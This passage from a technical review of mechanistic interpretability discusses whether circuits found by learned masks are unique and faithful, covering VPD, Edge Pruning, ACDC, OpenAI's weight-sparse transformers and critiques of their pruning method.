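Random masks test how well a decomposition works on average, but a few masks may still break the model. A 2026 successor, VPD, also searches for these harmful masks by gradient ascent on the numbers r_c. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied it to a language model with 67 million weights in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). About 10,000 components remained in use, with an average of 205 needed at each position in the text.

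VPD anneals p from 2.0 to 0.4 because higher values are easier to optimise. If two components are redundant, this schedule at first favours an equal split between them. Once p falls below 1, the split becomes unstable and either component can take over, as in Ichikawa's two-node graph. Chance can therefore determine which component VPD identifies as important.

The table gives the model's prediction loss under different masks.

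| Mask on each component | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Original model, no decomposition | 2.71 |
| All components fully on | 2.72 |
| Random value between g and 1 | 2.84 |
| 1 if g is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 |
| g itself | 2.99 |
| 1 if g is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 |

Rounding g at 0.5 raised the loss by 0.03, while rounding every positive g up to 1 lowered it by 0.05. Both changes are small compared with the 0.28 increase in loss from the original model to the one with the soft mask g. But VPD trains on a whole range of partial masks, so this is weak evidence about methods that train on one soft mask.

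Bushnaq and colleagues warn that adding g, or its rounded version, to the training loss would make reconstruction almost perfect without explaining more of the model. A plausible reason is that the network that predicts g is a transformer with access to the model's activations, so it could encode the answer in its choice of masks, even if the masks were hard.

The adversarial test is stricter. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because a search that can combine many tiny, unrelated effects could break even a good decomposition. They also found that methods without adversarial training can fit their training conditions too closely. Some transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that replace MLPs, raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when each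 received clean inputs, as in training, but by about 3 when the inputs contained errors from earlier replacements. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 across the two conditions.

VPD learned rather different components from different seeds. The average best cosine similarity between runs was 0.48 for output directions and 0.52 for input directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained to match each layer's activations reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network must have a single correct decomposition.

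### Whether a task has only one circuit

Either of the two redundant edges is a complete circuit, so even a perfect search has no unique answer. In small networks trained on logical functions, where exhaustive search is possible, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) also found that several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

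Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for different circuits that perform the same task. They used DiscoGP, a method from *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), which here selects edges with Gumbel noise and a straight-through gradient and replaces removed activations with zeros. It also trains the circuit so that the rest of the model performs at chance without it. After finding one circuit, Chen and colleagues penalised its edges and searched again. For the name-completion task, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that were both 100% accurate and shared only 96 edges.

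Two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46 edges, so this overlap is larger than chance, although they describe it as close to chance. Removing all the edges of either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained, so the two don't work as independent copies there. The shared edges may be essential, or the remaining parts of the model may interfere with the other circuit.

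Without the overlap penalty, 20 runs with different seeds had 20 edges in common, out of 6,560 that appeared in at least one run. Chen and colleagues take this ratio as evidence against a common core, but adding runs can lower the ratio and never raise it. Twenty random circuits of the same average size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20, and together they would cover about 15,000 edges. The results fit a small core with many interchangeable additions.

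Chen and colleagues did find a compact core, a chain of three edges from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. This chain alone was 86.7% accurate. Removing any one of its edges from the full model barely affected accuracy, but removing any two lowered it to about 32%. When they excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit above 80% accuracy for the whole task, but they found good circuits for each of its two name orders. The evidence for alternative circuits therefore depends on how broadly the researcher defines the task.

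### What changes the circuit

The loss has a large effect on agreement between seeds. Bhaskar and colleagues trained Edge Pruning with 12 seeds and found that most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 to 0.7. At 97.5% sparsity, the similarity between random circuits would be about 0.01. Chen and colleagues compared Edge Pruning's usual KL loss, which requires the circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every word, with a loss that scores only the task's answer. On name completion, the least similar pair of circuits had a similarity of 0.34 with the KL loss and 0.06 with the answer-only loss, plausibly because more circuits satisfy the narrower objective.

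The table shows their results for this task. Only rows for the same method are comparable.

| Method and setting | What varied | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning, KL loss | seed | 499 | 226 | 787 |
| Edge Pruning, task loss | seed | 320 | 35 | 644 |
| ACDC, corrupted activations | order of attention heads | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| ACDC, zeros | order of attention heads | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |

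ACDC uses no relaxation, but the circuits it finds depend on the arbitrary order in which it tests attention heads, so soft masks are not the only source of disagreement. These comparisons cannot isolate the bias a relaxation adds, because DiscoGP and Edge Pruning differ in their gates, losses and replacement activations.

The circuit found also depends on what replaces the removed activations. At the same threshold, ACDC kept about six times as many edges with zeros as with corrupted activations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models. Replacing activations with zeros led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than resampling them did. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. A third option, included in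 the benchmark *MIB* (2025), is to learn a fixed replacement for each component that minimizes the model's loss.

Small changes to the data can also alter the circuit. EAP selected different edges when Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that swapping in equivalent examples of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit.

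Circuits with different edges can still perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that models contain redundant pathways, including several in Llama-2 7B that write the same answer in parallel. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its own circuits were functionally interchangeable and found that they were not.

Planted circuits avoid the ambiguity only if no other circuit is valid. Chen and colleagues criticise Tracr-based benchmarks for assuming this, and *MIB* for rewarding the smallest circuit that performs well. A method that finds a different valid circuit can score poorly on these benchmarks.

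### Circuits on new data

Two circuits that agree on the examples used to find them may behave differently on other examples. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied this problem for other kinds of simplification. They trained transformers on balanced brackets and code completion, then simplified the models' internal representations by clustering them or reducing their dimensions. The simplified models matched the originals closely on familiar kinds of data but less well on systematically different data. Sometimes the original generalised and the simplified version failed, but sometimes the simplified version generalised better.

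*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a small example of how this can happen. A network had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only the two directions with the most variance preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature was at chance unless at least four directions were kept.

Neither experiment used learned masks, but a circuit is also a simplified model that researchers select using a limited set of examples. The CodeLlama circuit that Bhaskar and colleagues found using instruction-only prompts shows a similar divergence. When they switched to prompts with worked examples, the full model's accuracy rose from 82.0% to 89.3%, while the circuit's fell from 79.3% to 74.5%.

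## Training transformers with almost all weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is nonzero, so even a circuit with few parts can have too many connections to understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, describes models trained with as few as 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. The researchers then searched these models for the circuits behind simple tasks. Both the training and the search use hard choices throughout, and annealing changes only how many weights remain. Some of the circuits are small enough to trace by hand, but follow-up work in 2026 found that what a circuit extracted this way computes can differ from what the full model computes.

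### Keeping only the largest weights

Most of the models have eight layers and learned to predict Python code. After each optimizer step, training keeps the k weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the others to zero, except that each neuron and attention channel keeps at least four nonzero weights so that fewer of them go dead. The zeroed weights still receive gradients, so they can become nonzero again. Most models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in each layer.

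Training starts with all the weights, and the number kept falls linearly over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest, sparsest models. The OpenAI researchers multiply the usual learning rate by 1/√L0, where L0 is the current number of nonzero weights. The table shows what this schedule implies for a model that ends with 1 in 1,000 of its weights, with the 1/√L0 factor scaled to equal 1 at the start.

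| Share of training completed | Weights kept | Extra factor in the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 25% | 50% | 1.4 |
| 45% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 49.5% | 1.1% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 32 |

The schedule removes weights gradually in absolute number, but near the end it removes a large share of those that remain. About 91% of the weights still nonzero 49.5% of the way through training are set to zero in the next 0.5% of training. Zhu and Gupta's cubic schedule would instead take the last fifth of the pruning phase to go from 1% of weights nonzero to 0.1%.

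### What the ablations imply for gradual sharpening

Annealing helped only when the learning rate rose as the number of weights fell. A plausible reason is that the surviving weights have to grow. If a neuron sums n independent inputs of similar size, its weights need a typical size of about 1/√n to keep its output at the same scale. Cutting n from 2,000 to 2 makes the typical weight about 32 times larger. At an unchanged learning rate, each update would be about 32 times smaller relative to the weights, and a zeroed weight would rarely grow enough in one update to return.

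The benefit therefore comes from combining a schedule for annealing the number of weights with a suitable learning-rate schedule. With an ordinary learning-rate schedule, annealing would have seemed useless. The same could happen with soft gates, where an annealing schedule that fails may only need a different learning rate.

Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each gradient, was essential for stable training. Removing weights can suddenly change the network's output and produce a large gradient at the next step, which the high learning rate makes more damaging. A gradual schedule does not prevent these jumps, because each projection still removes weights abruptly. However, the ablation does not show that the projection causes the instability, and clipping is also common when training dense transformers.

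Most weights followed the planned annealing schedule, but a bug made the biases and the matrices that convert tokens to and from activations go from dense to sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training. Fixing this made the models very slightly worse in both capability and interpretability, so the researchers left the bug in. Gradual annealing is therefore unnecessary for at least some parameters.

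It is less clear how slowly the rest must change. The researchers report that annealing over a large part of training helps optimization substantially, but also that some schedules reached a similar final test loss after cutting the number of weights within the first few steps.

### A smooth penalty did slightly worse

The OpenAI researchers also tried the hard concrete gates of Louizos and colleagues on a small language-modelling task. When the sparsity penalty was strong, the model often switched off all its weights and stopped learning. To prevent this, they gave the penalty a fixed minimum, below which closing more gates no longer reduces it. They also started the gates from a random sparse pattern, whereas Louizos and colleagues start them all at about the same value.

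Even with these changes, the relaxation had a slightly higher loss than the hard projection at every sparsity level. This agrees with the results of Gale and colleagues for magnitude pruning. The comparison covered only the loss, not which connections each method kept.

### Finding the circuit for each task

The second hard choice is which part of the trained model performs a task. The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code. For each task, they froze the weights and learned a mask over the model's nodes. The nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and the channels through which layers read and write information. The mask removes a node by fixing its activation at its average over the training data. Edges are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

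Each node has a score s, which training clamps between −1 and 1, and the node stays if s is above 0. Training uses a straight-through estimator with the slope of a sigmoid. The loss is the task error plus a penalty on the number of nodes.

The clamp helps keep gates from getting stuck far from the threshold. At a temperature of 1, where the search for good settings began, the slope is 0.25 at s = 0 and 0.20 at s = ±1. At a temperature of 0.1, the slope would fall from 2.5 at s = 0 to about 0.0005 at s = ±1, so gates near the ends of the range would barely move. An automatic search tuned the temperature and other settings with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. The early runs usually gave poor circuits, so the result depends heavily on this tuning.

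After training, the method looks for the smallest number of nodes that gives a task loss of 0.15, which is equivalent to giving the correct answer 86% probability every time. This number sometimes differs substantially from the number in use at the end of mask training, even though the masks were already hard. The method also rescales and shifts the circuit's output scores, because a pruned model's confidence is often badly calibrated.

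Learned masks gave much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient-based scores did. Hard concrete gates did not improve on the learned masks. Circuits in the weight-sparse models had, on average across the tasks, about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

### How a circuit closes a quotation mark

In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) uses it as an example. It works in four steps:

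1. The opening mark activates one of two channels, depending on whether it is single or double.
2. Two neurons in the first layer combine these channels. One responds to either mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
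4. A positive signal there favours a double mark, and a negative signal favours a single one.

The attention head needs to attend to a quotation mark whatever the current token is, so its query, which determines what it attends to, should be constant. The researchers tested this by fixing the query at one value across the whole pretraining distribution. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's contribution. The channel that receives the copied signal also separates single from double quotation marks in ordinary code, outside the task. The researchers chose it as an especially clear example.

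Other circuits are harder to read. In one task, the model must decide whether to close one or two levels of nested brackets. The researchers explain a part of the circuit that has 6 channels, with 283 edges connecting them to the rest of the network. They leave out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 edges. Their explanation still correctly predicted that the full model would close too few brackets when a list is long, because the circuit represents nesting depth by averaging a signal over the preceding text, and a long list dilutes that signal. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake.

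### Leftover nodes and the cost of sparsity

The pruning algorithm often leaves nodes that the circuit does not need, so the researchers remove more by hand. In the bracket circuit, for example, one attention layer mostly amplified a signal from the layer before it. They removed the node that did this and scaled up the earlier signal to compensate. To check that the node was redundant, they replaced its activation in the full model with a linear function of the earlier activation. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the node's activation to zero. They warn that unrestricted rescaling could hide cases where a node carries several signals at once.

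Making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. Increasing the total number of weights, zeros included, improves the trade-off. Training on more data generally does not, because it lowers the pretraining loss but makes the circuits larger. As in DARTS, optimizing for longer can improve the training objective while making the discrete structure worse for the researcher's purpose.

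Circuit size is only one measure of interpretability. The researchers also tested whether they could restrict each node in a circuit to two values, which would make the node easier to describe. They gradually replaced each node's activation with a step function, using a sigmoid whose temperature fell during training. This usually harmed the circuits less when the model had more nonzero weights, although fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits. The best sparsity level therefore depends on whether small circuits or two-valued nodes matter more.

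Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. The researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists this as an open challenge.

### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

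In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on short stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

Drori then ran the pruning algorithm on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. A circuit of about 30 nodes solved it with more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. The algorithm can therefore assemble a circuit for a behaviour that the model never learned.

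Some nodes also behaved differently in the pruned model. One separated questions from statements only after pruning. In another circuit, an attention head that originally focused on the name in the sentence now attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded almost only to names.

The clearest failure appeared on new data. The model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could either match the first person's gender or choose the opposite of the second's. Drori ran the pruning 100 times on one model and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough loss. When both people had the same gender, many of these circuits chose almost entirely wrong answers and others answered correctly, while the full model was right 81% of the time. The circuits all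 came from the same trained weights, so different results from two models might only reflect the randomness of pruning.

Part of the problem is layer normalization, which rescales activations to a standard size. Pruning removes many contributions, which makes the total smaller, so normalization amplifies what remains. A few nodes can then produce an effect that originally required many. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. The change improved generalization in one model but worsened it in another.

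Drori set removed activations to zero, whereas the OpenAI researchers replaced them with averages, so the OpenAI circuits may be more faithful. The OpenAI researchers also checked that removing a circuit from the full model severely damages performance on the circuit's task. This shows that the circuit's nodes matter, but not that they play the same roles in the full model as in the circuit. Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and leaves open whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand.

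Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) address that question without extracting circuits in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a rule describing those places. To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not. A rule counts as good if it applies to no more than half of the text and restoring the weight recovers at least 75% of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25% in the second. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights with such a rule.

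| Model | One new text sample (%) | Reliably across ten new samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense story model | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models have the same architecture, so the difference between them is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to explain. But even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights have no reliable short description.

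### Sparsifying a model after dense training

Counting edges can exaggerate how much simpler a sparse circuit is. If each of ten nodes in a dense model feeds the same ten others, the circuit has 100 edges. Removing 90% of the model's weights at random would leave about 10 of those edges, but the circuit would still have 20 nodes.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) found this effect in vision transformers pruned after ordinary training. Using learned masks similar to OpenAI's, Zhang extracted a circuit for each of 100 image classes. At 70% and 90% sparsity, the circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the dense model's circuits. But they used 15.6% to 15.9% of the nodes, compared with 15.0% in the dense model. The circuits had fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

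Drori measured circuit size in nodes and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two tasks, so OpenAI's result probably isn't due only to counting edges. Zhang suggests that sparsity during training lets the network organize its computation around the few available connections, whereas later pruning removes weights from a computation that is already in place. If so, the structure depends on when weights are removed. However, the two experiments also differ in sparsity level, data and architecture. As a direct test, Zhang proposes training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch.

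Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, convert a trained model by approximating each weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices. This creates new intermediate units with few connections. They applied the method to GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned the nonzero values, and compared the result with a model they had trained by OpenAI's method. Both had 26.8 million nonzero weights in their layers, and their losses were 3.44 and 3.45. The conversion used less than 1% as much data as the sparse training run, not counting GPT-2's original training data.

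The two models' circuits were about equally compact on two of the four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained with sparse weights hardly affected performance, or even improved it. Removing the converted model's circuits harmed performance on all four tasks. The comparison is a mild test of OpenAI's method, because only about 68% of the weights were zero and Yan and colleagues left out the limit on activations. Still, it shows that two models with the same number of weights and nearly the same loss can give circuits of very different quality.

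Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave the weights dense and make the attention connections sparse after ordinary training. In models with up to 7 billion weights, they kept about 0.4% of these connections without raising the pretraining loss.

The OpenAI researchers tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one by training the sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about ending a line of code with a colon. These preliminary results suggest that some features correspond across the two models, although training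 the bridges encourages that correspondence.

### Whether another schedule would give different circuits

No published experiment appears to have compared the circuits of weight-sparse models trained with different annealing schedules, but at least the individual connections probably differ. A schedule that removes most weights in the first few steps selects among weights still close to their random starting values, while a slower schedule selects after the network has learned something about the task. Zeroed weights can return, but early selections tend to persist under this kind of projection. The OpenAI researchers doubt that their method explores different sets of connections as efficiently as it could.

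As with pruning masks, a difference between schedules would have to exceed the difference between seeds to count as an effect of the schedule. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, roughly estimate the difference between seeds. They trained transformers to choose the next step in simple logical proofs, with three seeds at each of five sparsity levels. They grouped each circuit's connections by layer and component type, then measured the Jaccard similarity between circuits' ten highest-scoring groups.

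| Weights set to zero | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.53 |
| 75% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.38 |

Agreement was highest at intermediate sparsity, but this may partly reflect how many groups were available. When Sheng and Fu repeatedly extracted circuits from a single model, the circuits had a similarity of 0.78 to 0.80. At 75% sparsity, random choices of the same size would have scored 0.75 to 0.77. The groups are also so broad that two circuits can match without sharing any neurons.

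How similarity is measured can reverse the conclusion. Sheng and Fu compared the ten most-used attention heads in a dense model and a 75%-sparse one, and found a similarity of 0.67. Many heads had tied scores, and the procedure had broken ties by the heads' position in the list. Breaking ties at random lowered the similarity to 0.03.

An experiment comparing schedules would need shared starting weights, several runs per schedule and repeated pruning of each model, because Drori found large differences between pruning runs. It would also need to control the time spent at full sparsity, since longer training can itself enlarge circuits. The OpenAI researchers have already trained models with slow and rapid schedules to similar test losses, so a natural first test would be to extract and compare those models' circuits.
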